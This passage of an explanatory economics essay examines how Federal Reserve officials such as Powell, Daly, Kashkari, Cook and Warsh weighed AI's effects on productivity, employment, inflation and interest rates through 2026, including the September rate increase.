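News coverage sometimes made the minutes sound more definite than they were. Axios' *Fed minutes show deep divide over rate cuts* (2026) reported that several officials expected "AI-related technologies" to reduce inflation. The minutes refer to "technological or regulatory developments", so some of those officials may have been thinking of deregulation. Support for Warsh's argument may therefore have been weaker than the article suggested. BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split* also found some optimism about AI in the minutes, but predicted that Warsh would have a hard time persuading the committee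 to cut rates.

### Powell on jobs

Jerome Powell took questions about AI after both meetings. In January, a reporter asked whether AI was replacing entry-level workers. Powell answered that there seemed to be some connection between AI and the low hiring of recent graduates, but that AI was "not the main or only driver", according to Rev's transcript, *Fed Chair Statement on Interest Rates*. This was a sensible reading, since higher interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed substantially.

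Powell also noted that large companies tended to mention AI when they announced layoffs or hiring freezes. Such announcements are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs, because investors would probably rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that its sales are poor.

Powell expected AI to raise wages eventually, as earlier technologies had, but thought it could eliminate jobs in the short run and significantly affect the workforce and society. "We don't really have the tools to address the concerns that may arise," he said, four weeks before Cook's speech. His statement was blunter than hers, but he didn't explain which concerns he meant or why the Fed's tools would fail. Cook's is more useful because it identifies a condition, the absence of slack, that economists can at least try to check.

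By March, Powell was describing a labor market with almost no growth. After correcting for likely overcounting, the Fed's staff estimated that private employers had added no jobs on net over about six months. The labor force had also stopped growing, mainly because of lower immigration, so unemployment stayed level. Powell called this a "zero employment growth equilibrium" in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2026), and said it was not a comfortable balance. In January, he had already questioned whether an economy with no job growth could count as being at maximum employment.

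### Powell on productivity

In January, a reporter asked Powell how the Fed could cut rates without causing inflation when the economy was growing so fast. He replied that it depends on whether potential output is growing just as fast. Rising productivity, he said, could explain why output was growing well while hiring was weak. But he also mentioned some Fed lore, that when GDP and labor market data conflict, the labor market data usually turn out to be right. If statisticians later revised GDP growth down, measured productivity growth would fall too.

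Instead, the next revision went the other way: February's cut to the 2025 job count made productivity growth look faster.

Another reporter asked about critics who thought the Fed used backward-looking models that neglected AI. Powell said officials had been discussing higher productivity for years and knew it might or might not last. If anyone had better models, he added, "bring them on". His reply answers the criticism that the Fed had ignored productivity, but not that it gave productivity too little weight.

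The forecasts that officials submitted in March help with the second charge. Their median forecast was for GDP to grow 2.4 percent in 2026 and for unemployment to end the year at 4.4 percent, the same as in February. If the labor force and working hours don't grow, then:

productivity growth = output growth − growth in hours = 2.4 − 0 = 2.4 percent

That is slightly faster than the average since late 2019. Yet the median official expected only one quarter-point cut in 2026, with inflation at 2.7 percent. The calculation is rough, because the medians may come from different officials and the labor force could start growing again. But it suggests that officials were already counting on strong productivity growth and didn't think it justified large cuts.

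They had also raised their median estimate of long-run GDP growth from 1.8 to 2 percent. Powell attributed this to an improvement in productivity, but said it was "not because of generative AI". The improvement had started four or five years earlier, and like Jefferson he thought the pandemic's labor shortages might explain it. He thought the effects of generative AI had hardly begun. The reporter who raised the subject pointed out that officials had also raised their estimate of the long-run policy rate, which is what Jefferson's theory predicts.

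### Are data centers raising prices?

Asked in March whether AI productivity should lower inflation and interest rates, Powell urged caution. He said companies were building data centers everywhere and bidding for the goods and services they needed, which he thought was probably raising both inflation "at the margin" and the neutral rate in the near term. Over time, AI could lower inflation if it expanded supply faster than demand, but he said nobody could know in advance whether it would.

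His answer was similar to Barr's and Jefferson's. A month earlier, Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) had reported that such views put officials at odds with the Trump administration.

*Jerome Powell says you're right to blame data centers* (Roytburg, 2026) went further than Powell did. It left out his qualifier "at the margin", and its headline presented him as blaming data centers for people's bills. Powell had talked about the materials and services used in construction and did not mention household bills.

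Electricity bills were a concern, though. Roytburg cites a Goldman Sachs warning that consumer electricity prices could rise 6 percent from 2026 to 2027, partly because of data centers. In 2025, utilities asked regulators for a record $31 billion in rate increases, more than double the year before. If electricity accounts for 2 percent of household spending, a 6 percent rise adds 0.12 percentage points to inflation, and data centers would cause only part of that. "At the margin" is about right for the effect on national inflation, even if poorer households feel the increase much more.

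Data centers can also make electricity cheaper. Suppose a power grid costs $1 billion a year and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the grid costs them 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centers use another 2.5 billion without requiring new lines, the cost falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $400 million a year to serve them and spreads that over all customers, the cost per kilowatt-hour rises to 11.2 cents.

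In February, an interviewer told San Francisco Fed President Mary Daly that the head of the California utility PG&E expected data centers to bring wholesale electricity prices down. Daly thought prices could fall later, once power companies had built more capacity. For now, demand for power exceeded supply, and old equipment, regulation and shortages of parts such as transformers were slowing construction.

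### Daly and the factory floor

Daly gave her main speech on AI in San Jose on February 17, the same day as Barr's speech in New York. She argued that "transformations take time" and used electricity as her example.

Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry established the principles of electric power between the 1820s and the 1840s. Commercial electric lighting arrived in 1879, and Nikola Tesla developed an alternating-current motor in the 1880s. But strong productivity gains came only between 1920 and 1940, nearly a century after the first discoveries.

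Part of the delay was the time it took to build power stations and lines, and the rest came from the way factories worked. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft and belts carried the power to the machines, which had to stand near the shaft. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor still had the shaft, the belts and the same layout. The larger gains came from the *unit drive*, which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, but they first had to redesign the factory and retrain the workers.

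Daly thought most companies were using AI like the one big motor. Banks, for example, use it to review loan documents and check finished applications. This saves time and money, but the process of making a loan stays the same. She said technology would make a transformation possible, while "ideas will determine when it transforms". Waller similarly said the biggest gains would come from rethinking workflows.

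The comparison with electricity is a good reason not to dismiss AI just because national productivity data show little effect so far. It is much less useful for predicting when the effect will arrive, because the date depends on which events in the two histories one matches. The San Francisco Fed's chart has question marks in place of a date for AI's productivity gains. The dates in the table are based on the assumption that AI will take as long as electricity did to reach the factory changes of the 1920s.

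| Starting point for electricity | Starting point for AI | Delay for electricity | Implied date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principles, 1830s | Foundations of computing and AI, 1940s | About 90 years | 2030s |
| Commercial lighting, 1879 | Machine learning from data, 1990s | About 45 years | Around 2040 |
| Commercial lighting, 1879 | ChatGPT, 2022 | About 45 years | Late 2060s |

There are good reasons to expect AI to move faster than the technology in the last row. People could use ChatGPT on devices they already owned, whereas electricity required wires to every building. Daly said that AI was moving more quickly. But companies still have to reorganize their work, and better software doesn't necessarily help managers do that faster.

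### Gains in firms, little in the national data

Businesses in the nine western states of Daly's district told the San Francisco Fed that AI was saving them time and money in consumer research, back-office work, sales and product development. Studies of call centers, software teams and other workplaces also found savings. But a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which the San Francisco Fed cites in the notes to the speech, found that AI had little effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

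Daly offered several explanations. It could be too early for the gains to appear in national figures, or firms could be too busy learning new tools to rethink their business. It was also possible that AI was useful but would not transform the economy.

In the interview after the speech, published as *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly on AI and the Economy* (2026), Daly distinguished one-time savings from lasting growth, as Jefferson had, and said she was looking for a technology that would keep producing new improvements. She said it was "undeniable" that productivity growth had risen, but that firms might just be cutting costs because of tariffs or a slowing economy.

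This distinction matters less for interest rates than it might seem, because firms don't all adopt AI at once. Suppose AI raises each firm's productivity by 10 percent, once, and 5 percent of the economy adopts it every year. A central banker would then see national productivity growth about 0.5 percentage points higher each year (0.05 × 10) for 20 years.

### Looking below the averages

Daly wanted the Fed to look for evidence in individual firms and industries before it appeared in national data, as Greenspan had done in the 1990s. In the interview, she said she would ask, among other things, whether data centers were raising construction wages and metal prices, and whether industries that used AI were passing on less of their higher costs to customers.

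The second question is more useful for deciding whether AI is lowering inflation. Suppose wages rise 4 percent at both accounting firms and restaurants. Restaurants raise prices 4 percent, but accountants, who use AI, raise fees only 1 percent. If labor is the main cost and the accountants' profit margins hold steady, their productivity has risen by about 3 percent. If their margins shrink, they may be short of customers. Interest rates should be lower in that case too, but the reason would be weak demand rather than an AI-driven increase in supply.

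Even a clear result for accountants wouldn't show what is happening across the whole economy. Clients who save on accounting fees can spend more elsewhere, and restaurants and hospitals may still be raising prices. Interviews with executives may be biased, because those who have just spent a lot on AI have a reason to say it works. Daly's approach could give the Fed an earlier warning than national data, but it also makes it easier for officials to find the evidence they were hoping for.

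Daly did not think the evidence was strong enough yet. Monetary policy takes 12 to 18 months to have its full effect, so the Fed can't wait for certainty, but she wanted some confidence that the expected effects of AI were materializing. That put her between Warsh, who wanted to act before the official data confirmed the gains, and Goolsbee, who wanted to see inflation fall first. She did not say how much evidence would be enough.

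### New jobs that don't last

Daly was more optimistic than Cook about jobs. She said no technology in history had reduced total employment, and that AI was mostly replacing tasks and helping workers. Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, had told her he was hiring more coders than he was laying off. He let go of people whose skills hadn't kept up or who weren't the right fit.

Her best evidence for concern was what had happened to prompt engineers, who specialize in writing instructions for AI models. In a 2023 talk, she had used them as an example of the jobs AI would create. By February 2026, she said, those jobs were themselves being replaced. If new occupations can disappear within three years, workers would have to retrain repeatedly even if AI created as many jobs as it eliminated, and some would be between jobs each time. Unemployment could stay higher even though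 total employment kept growing, which would support Cook's concern about u*.

Daly advised workers to learn to use AI and build durable skills. That is reasonable advice for a student in San Jose, but it doesn't help much with estimating how many unemployed people a rate cut could put back to work.

She was also worried about weaknesses in the labor market that had less to do with AI. Health care and education accounted for most of the job growth, and the rest of the economy had been losing jobs. She had supported the January decision to hold rates, but also saw a case for a cut to help the job market, according to Reuters' *Fed must dig deep on AI impact to make right rate calls*.

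### Kashkari and the competition for money

At a business conference in Fargo, North Dakota, on February 19, Minneapolis Fed President Neel Kashkari said of interest rates, "My guess is we're pretty close to neutral" (Grossman, *Fed's Kashkari*, 2026). According to Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026), he also said that AI investment might be raising the neutral rate and that AI could boost productivity over five to ten years. That summary is one line in a table that wrongly lists Goolsbee as silent on AI, so it may not be fully reliable, but it is consistent with Kashkari's earlier statements.

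Kashkari had explained his reasoning in October 2025, at an event with OpenAI's chief economist. Data centers offered investors a better return, so they were attracting money that might otherwise have paid for buildings, according to Kitco's *Fed's Kashkari says he's skeptical AI is replacing workers* (2025). The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Fed cuts might not lead to lower mortgage rates* reported his conclusion that mortgages might stay expensive even if the Fed cut its rate.

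Suppose an investor can earn 7 percent by lending to a data center. A developer who wants to build apartments has to offer about as much for a loan of similar risk, and some apartment projects that made sense at 5 percent no longer do. A higher neutral rate therefore shifts investment from housing to data centers. If the Fed tried to revive the apartment projects with much lower rates while the data centers were still going up, builders would compete for the same workers and materials. Kashkari warned that cuts well beyond what the economy justified would lead to very low unemployment and very high inflation.

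At the time of the October event, Kashkari supported two more quarter-point cuts that year to protect the labor market. In January 2026, he said AI infrastructure investment had helped keep the economy resilient, according to PYMNTS's *AI Infrastructure Investment Has Kept Economy Strong*, but that inflation was still too high. He also called Warsh "a very well qualified pick", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis Fed President has 'cautious optimism' about economy* (2026), though his view of AI gave little support to Warsh's case for lower rates.

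### Was the policy rate above neutral?

Daly thought policy was slightly or modestly restrictive. She said that if the neutral policy rate was about 3 percent, the Fed was roughly 0.75 percentage points above it, which would leave room for about three quarter-point cuts once inflation was on a good path. Kashkari thought the Fed was already nearly at neutral, and Goolsbee suspected policy wasn't restrictive at all.

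Much of this disagreement could come from different ways of adjusting for inflation. A neutral policy rate of 3 percent corresponds to an r* of 1 percent plus inflation at the 2 percent target, but inflation was about 3 percent in February. The table uses a policy rate of 3.6 percent and an r* of 1 percent.

| Inflation rate used | Inflation-adjusted policy rate | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|
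| 3 percent, the past year's rate | 0.6 percent | Mildly stimulating |
| 2.5 percent | 1.1 percent | About neutral |
| 2 percent, the Fed's target | 1.6 percent | Mildly restrictive |

People deciding whether to borrow care about future inflation, so the last row applies if inflation is about to fall to 2 percent. If inflation stays at 3 percent, the first row applies, and policy is not restrictive even before a cut.

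AI investment would change every row. If it raised r* from 1 to 1.5 percent, the policy rate in the last row would be about neutral instead of mildly restrictive. Someone who agreed with Daly about inflation could then agree with Kashkari that there was little room for cuts.

An effect of that size would be nearly impossible to detect. Daly said the available models could put the neutral rate anywhere from −3 to 11 percent, so nobody should use them to make "surgical adjustments". That caution also applies to her own figure of 0.75 points.

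## The September 2026 rate increase

By September 2026, the argument over whether the policy rate was above neutral had narrowed a lot. On September 16 the FOMC raised the rate by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. The vote was 12–0, as Rogers reported in *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision* (2026). The increase was the first since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). Warsh, who chaired the meeting, voted for the increase less than a year after arguing that AI would make room for cuts. Waller, who had wanted a cut in January, also voted for the increase.

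The decision was the first real test of what officials had said about AI in February, but war in the Middle East had since pushed up oil prices, which complicated the test.

### How the committee got there

At Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June, the committee unanimously held rates steady, but many officials now expected to raise them before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady in Warsh's first meeting* (2026). In July the committee voted 9–3 to hold. Neel Kashkari, Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed and Lorie Logan of the Dallas Fed wanted a quarter-point increase, according to Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady, with internal dissent* (2026). Kashkari's dissent fits his view in February that the policy rate was already close to neutral, because it then wouldn't take much extra inflation to make the rate too low.

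Officials had also begun to see AI investment as a possible source of inflation. In January and March, those who connected technology with inflation mostly hoped it would bring inflation down. In June, most participants thought growth above the economy's potential, partly due to AI investment, could make inflation more persistent, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC minutes participants generally saw upside risks to price stability as elevated* (2026). By July, officials were worried that the Iran war, tariffs and AI spending were raising prices, according to PBS's *Many Fed officials think higher rates will be needed*.

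### The inflation behind the decision

Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, said inflation "is too high and has been for too long". He said the labor market was in good shape, with unemployment around 4.1 percent, and that too many categories of prices were still rising by more than 3 percent. He also thought it would be hard to call financial conditions restrictive. "So we removed a dose of accommodation," he said, which implies he thought the old rate had been stimulating the economy.

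The Federal Reserve staff told the committee that August PCE inflation was probably 3.8 percent, or 3.6 percent under a new method that the Bureau of Economic Analysis was about to introduce. On September 30, the bureau published a figure of 3.4 percent, with 3.0 percent excluding food and energy, as Rugaber reported in *Fed minutes* (2026). The committee had therefore voted on an estimate that was a little too high, but this probably made no difference, because even the core figure was a full point above the target.

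The table subtracts inflation from the policy rate. The last two rows use the median forecasts that officials submitted in September.

| Date | Policy rate | PCE inflation | Inflation-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| After the September increase | 3.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| End of 2027 (forecast) | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

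By this measure, policy was slightly looser after the increase than in February, because inflation had risen by more than the policy rate. Excluding food and energy, inflation was 3.0 percent both times, so policy was slightly tighter. The new method complicates the comparison because it lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 points, but the change was small either way.

Most of the tightening in the forecasts comes in 2027, when inflation falls and the policy rate stays unchanged. The same effect had lent some support to Warsh's case for cutting early, but in September the median official wanted policy to tighten this way.

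The median forecast also had unemployment staying at about 4.1 percent through 2027, so it did not include a wave of AI unemployment in that period, whatever officials thought about the long run.

President Trump, who had repeatedly called for cuts, accused the committee of raising rates to hurt him politically. Rugaber reported that Trump didn't single out Warsh. The senators who suspected in April that Warsh would simply deliver the cuts Trump wanted were wrong, at least in the first few months.

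### How much weight did AI carry?

Warsh did not mention AI in his opening statement in September. The closest he came was saying that the Fed wanted to stop price changes in some sectors from broadening.

The Fed's staff attributed most of the rise in inflation over the past year to earlier tariff increases, higher energy and input costs from geopolitical events, and higher prices for technology goods because of the AI build-out. They didn't say how much each contributed. Participants thought AI's effect on goods prices was growing as the effect of tariffs faded, according to *Fed Minutes Reveal AI Boom Is Becoming a Monetary-Policy Problem* (2026), a post about the minutes on the blog Bureaucracy Times. Everyone supported the rate increase, and a couple of participants gave AI as one reason, saying a higher policy rate would help keep price increases from energy and AI from spreading and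 becoming persistent.

The Goldman Sachs economists Rindels and David Mericle estimated that AI was adding about 0.45 percentage points to core PCE inflation, according to Almazora (2026), in *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote*. They thought only about half of this was a genuine increase in prices and that the rest came from measurement problems. For example, if a software subscription costs more but now includes an AI assistant, some of the higher price pays for a better product, and statisticians have difficulty measuring how much.

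Without the 0.45 points attributed to AI, August's core inflation would have been 2.55 percent instead of 3.0 percent. Subtracting only the half that reflects real price increases leaves about 2.8 percent. Either way, inflation would have been above target, and the Fed would still have had a case for raising rates, though a weaker one. Raising rates to fight the mismeasured half would be a mistake, since people are not paying more for the same thing.

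AI may also have pushed up interest rates through the bond market. Yields on two- to ten-year Treasury bonds rose about 0.35 percentage points between the July and September meetings. The Fed's staff noted that market commentators partly blamed heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure, which competes with government borrowing for investors' money. Kashkari had made a similar argument about data centers and mortgages in 2025. But strong economic data, the war and expectations of a rate increase also raised yields, and nobody has a good estimate of AI's share.

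### Cook turns from jobs to prices

In February, Cook's main worry about AI was unemployment that lower rates might not cure. By the autumn, her main worry was inflation. She had mentioned both risks from the start, so her emphasis had changed more than her views.

The change was already visible on May 27, when Cook (2026) told a Stanford audience in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* that inflation was "clearly moving in the wrong direction". Gasoline was the main cause, but she warned that AI could add another shock on top of tariffs and energy. Companies had announced more than $1.5 trillion of data-center plans but had carried out only a small part of them. Chips, software and other high-tech equipment had become much more expensive, wages in specialized construction trades had picked up, and electricity and water prices had each risen about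 5 percent in a year.

She repeated that AI could eliminate jobs before it created new ones, but said there was no conclusive evidence of this yet. Unemployment was 4.3 percent, in line with estimates of the natural rate. Most small businesses in a Fed survey said AI had not changed their labor costs. She wanted to hold rates steady but was prepared to raise them if inflation didn't start falling soon.

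Cook voted for the September increase. Twelve days later, on September 28, she spoke at Oakland Tech Week (*Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy*, 2026). Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* that she expected productivity gains to lower inflation modestly "within the next few years", but not soon enough to offset the pressure building in late 2026. On jobs, she saw only limited evidence of widespread disruption.

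On October 1, Cook told New York Fed President John Williams that AI's effect on prices was one of her main concerns for 2027, Saphir reported. She worried about when the productivity gains would come and where the next shortage would appear. Central banks have usually ignored price increases caused by supply problems, because higher rates can't produce more oil and can put people out of work. Cook now thought the best response might sometimes differ, depending on which sectors a shock affects.

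### Confined or spreading?

In the September speech, Cook separated two kinds of price increase. Chips and computers become scarce and their prices jump when companies shift their spending toward AI. These increases should ease as manufacturers catch up, and she thought fighting them with interest rates "could be a mistake" because the Fed's tools are too blunt to target one sector. She was more concerned about data centers driving up the cost of construction, labor and energy, which the whole economy uses.

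To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose households spend 2 percent of their budgets on technology and its price rises 20 percent in a year.

| Case | Technology prices | All other prices | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage, confined to technology | +20% | +2% | 2.4% |
| Shortage, spreading | +20% | +3% | 3.3% |
| Shortage over, had been confined | +2% | +2% | 2.0% |
| Shortage over, had spread | +2% | +3% | 3.0% |

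If the increase stays confined, inflation returns to 2 percent on its own. To get there sooner, the Fed would have to push the rise in all other prices down to about 1.6 percent, which would weaken business at restaurants and hairdressers that have nothing to do with chips. If the increase spreads, inflation stays at 3 percent after the shortage ends, and higher rates make more sense.

It's hard to tell which of these was happening in the autumn of 2026. Goolsbee thought the price pressure was spreading. In an October interview quoted by Almazora, he said it was "starting to feel like aggregate overheating", with prices rising in places that had little to do with data centers. In February his evidence had been mostly anecdotes, like the one from Cedar Rapids. At the October FOMC meeting, many participants said AI demand was raising the prices of technology goods, and several said the pressure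 had spread beyond industries directly affected by data-center construction (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*).

Electricians' wages may have soared, but pay growth overall was slowing, which suggests that data centers weren't bidding up the price of labor in general. The employment cost index for private-sector workers rose 3.3 percent in the year to June, and average hourly earnings rose 3.1 percent in the year to August, both smaller increases than a year earlier. Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. The labor cost of producing a typical product was therefore rising by only about 1.2 percent a year (3.3 − 2.1), which is too little to explain inflation above 3 percent.

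Inflation can also spread through materials, energy and transport without going through wages. Some of that was probably happening, but it is difficult to attribute to AI in particular because an oil shock spreads the same way.

The Goldman economists thought AI's contribution to core inflation would peak at 0.5 percentage points at the end of 2026 and fall to 0.1 points by the end of 2027, as prices for memory chips and computers rose more slowly. If they are right, most of the problem was confined and Cook's advice to leave it alone applies. Their forecast depends heavily on supply catching up with a boom that others expect to keep growing. Almazora cites an expectation that AI companies will invest about $1 trillion in 2027, or roughly 3 percent of GDP.

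### Can higher rates slow the AI boom?

Paul Donovan, the chief economist of UBS Global Wealth Management, doubted it. He thought the Fed had little influence over oil prices or AI demand, so it could offset them only by pushing the parts of the economy that respond to interest rates close to recession. Those are mostly people with mortgages and car loans, and small businesses that borrow to pay their staff. The biggest AI companies have so far spent with little regard for borrowing costs.

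A technology company that expects a data center to earn 15 percent a year will probably build it whether it borrows at 5 or 5.25 percent, but the same quarter-point difference may stop a family from buying a house it can barely afford.

The worry about the September increase was that it would reduce spending without affecting the companies building AI. Cook had warned in February of a similar problem with a rate cut, which would raise spending without helping the people AI had put out of work. Both problems arise because AI changes one part of the economy, while the Fed has a single interest rate for all of it.

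Donovan's objection is weaker if the Fed only wants to slow total spending, no matter whose. Building fewer houses would free up electricians and concrete for data centers, which would relieve the shortages even if AI investment didn't fall, but it would hurt home buyers and builders. Hammack accepted that higher rates would slow activity outside AI, and said she was trying to pull growth back "a little bit". Smaller AI developers that depend on borrowed money are also more sensitive to rates than the largest companies.

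Warsh said he did not expect the Fed to need to harm the labor market to bring inflation down. Charles Evans, Goolsbee's predecessor at the Chicago Fed, said this deserved more explanation. He had a point, because if the increase works by reducing spending, some firms will hire less, and firms were already barely hiring. Warsh could answer that productivity gains will also help lower inflation, but he had stopped promising when those gains would arrive.

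### Warsh's questions and his task force

Warsh was more tentative about AI in his August 28 speech at the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference than in anything he had written before becoming chair. He called AI "a new variable — potentially a new factor of production" and asked whether it would cause a significant and lasting rise in productivity, and if so, when. In late 2025 he had treated such a rise as more or less certain.

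He was much firmer about inflation. He said the Fed had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving to its goal "clearly and at sufficient speed". Under that standard, hopes that AI will raise productivity don't justify a rate cut unless the gains show up in falling inflation, which is close to what Goolsbee had asked for in February. In October, at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Thailand, Warsh told central bankers to recognize AI investment as a shock to both prices and demand, though he still expected gains in wealth and productivity over time.

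Warsh also set up several task forces to review how the Fed works. Irwin reported that the one on AI has three members: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to work with Anthropic. Its recommendations on what AI means for policy were due by the end of 2026.

The three know a great deal about the technology and about economic growth. But all have ties to companies that build AI or invest in it, and those companies benefit if the Fed believes in a productivity boom and keeps interest rates low. None is known mainly for work on unemployment, the subject of Cook's February warning, so the Fed would be wise to get a second opinion on that subject.

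### October, and expectations for December

The FOMC left rates unchanged on October 28. In the October edition of the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh said the committee wanted more information. Business investment was probably growing at a double-digit pace, led by high-tech equipment, though other kinds had picked up too. Borrowing had become harder for some businesses and households, but he would not call financial conditions tight.

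Almost all officials at that meeting thought further rate increases would probably be appropriate. The vast majority said high energy prices were still feeding inflation, while a smaller group, described as "many," mentioned AI.

The next meeting was scheduled for December 8 and 9. Lichtenberg reported that in mid-November traders saw a 96 percent chance of a quarter-point increase and assigned most of the remaining 4 percent to a half-point increase.

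### The labor market at the end of 2026

Unemployment fell from 4.3 percent in January to 4.0 percent in November. But hiring had stalled, and employers cut 6,000 jobs on net, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The economy grew fast in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, Axios reported in November.

This supports Goolsbee's argument that weak job counts were a poor measure of slack when the labor force was hardly growing. Waller had voted for a cut in January because he was worried about jobs, but the Fed didn't cut and unemployment still fell.

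The figures are less useful for judging Warsh and Miran. Inflation was higher in August than when they were calling for cuts, so AI had clearly not made the room for lower rates that they expected. But the war explains a lot of this, and they could not have known about it. Their longer-term forecast may still come true, but rate cuts made in February because of it would have been adding to spending just as oil and AI pushed prices up.

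Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). If monthly layoffs run at about 1.1 percent of roughly 160 million jobs, as they did at the end of 2025, about 1.8 million people lose their jobs in a typical month, and AI would account for about 0.3 percent of them. The count includes some cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway, and it omits jobs that companies left unfilled because of AI.

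Goldman also estimated that data-center construction had raised employment in related work 319,000 above its trend. For now, building AI may be supporting more jobs than companies say AI has eliminated. But a graphic designer who loses work to AI can't easily become an electrician, and many of the construction jobs will end once the data centers are built.

Workers' share of income looks worse. Pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). Cho and Williams use a higher figure, 55 percent, which covers only nonfarm businesses. Fornaro and Wolf's model predicts a falling share when machines take over more tasks, and Cook had suggested in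 February that AI might shift income toward the well-off.

But AI isn't needed to explain much of the recent decline. Workers' share changes roughly as follows:

change in share = pay growth − productivity growth − inflation = 3.3 − 2.1 − 3.4 = −2.2 percent

For a share of about half, that is a fall of 1.1 percentage points in a year. If inflation had been 2 percent, with the same pay and productivity, the share would have fallen only about 0.4 points. The calculation is rough because consumer prices aren't the same as the prices of what American firms produce, but it suggests that inflation above the Fed's 2 percent target accounted for more than half of the fall. Expensive oil probably contributed, because it raises the profits of American oil producers.

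None of this tested Cook's warning, which was about what the Fed should do if AI raised unemployment during a boom. By late 2026 the economy was booming and inflation was above target, as in her scenario, but unemployment had fallen. Some people may have given up looking for work and so not been counted as unemployed, and the share of people in the labor force was unusually low in early summer before recovering somewhat in August. Even so, an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent is hard to reconcile with AI displacing workers on a large scale.

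The Fed had also been raising rates, so it learned nothing about whether cuts would help people who had lost their jobs to AI. In May, Cook said she would be prepared to lower rates if the labor market deteriorated, and she made no exception for job losses caused by AI. If unemployment starts to rise while inflation is still near 3 percent, she will have to decide how much of that unemployment she considers slack.
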